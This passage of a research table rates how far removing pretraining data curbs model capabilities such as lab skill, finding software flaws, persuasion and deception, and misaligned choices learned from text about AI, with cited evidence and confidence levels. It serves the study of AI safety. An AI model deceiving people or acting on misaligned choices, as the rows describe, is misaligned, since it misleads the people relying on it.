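| Practical laboratory skill | Unknown; some probably survives | VCT-style scores in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, with no unfiltered twin | Low |
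| Published software flaws | Mostly disappear, but a prompt restores them | Analogy with specialist facts; Xiao and colleagues on fixes as a guide to flaws | Moderate |
| Finding new software flaws | Mostly survives unless code goes too | Reports on how Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview; no deletion test | Moderate |
| Persuasion and deception | Mostly survive | Argument from how widely other text teaches them; no deletion test | Moderate |
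| Toxicity and harmful compliance | Weaken somewhat, and may become harder to train away | Experiments by Maini and colleagues, Li and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues on small models | Moderate |
| Misaligned choices learned from text about AI | Become less frequent, but less so than when developers add good examples | One set of models from Tice and colleagues | Low to moderate |
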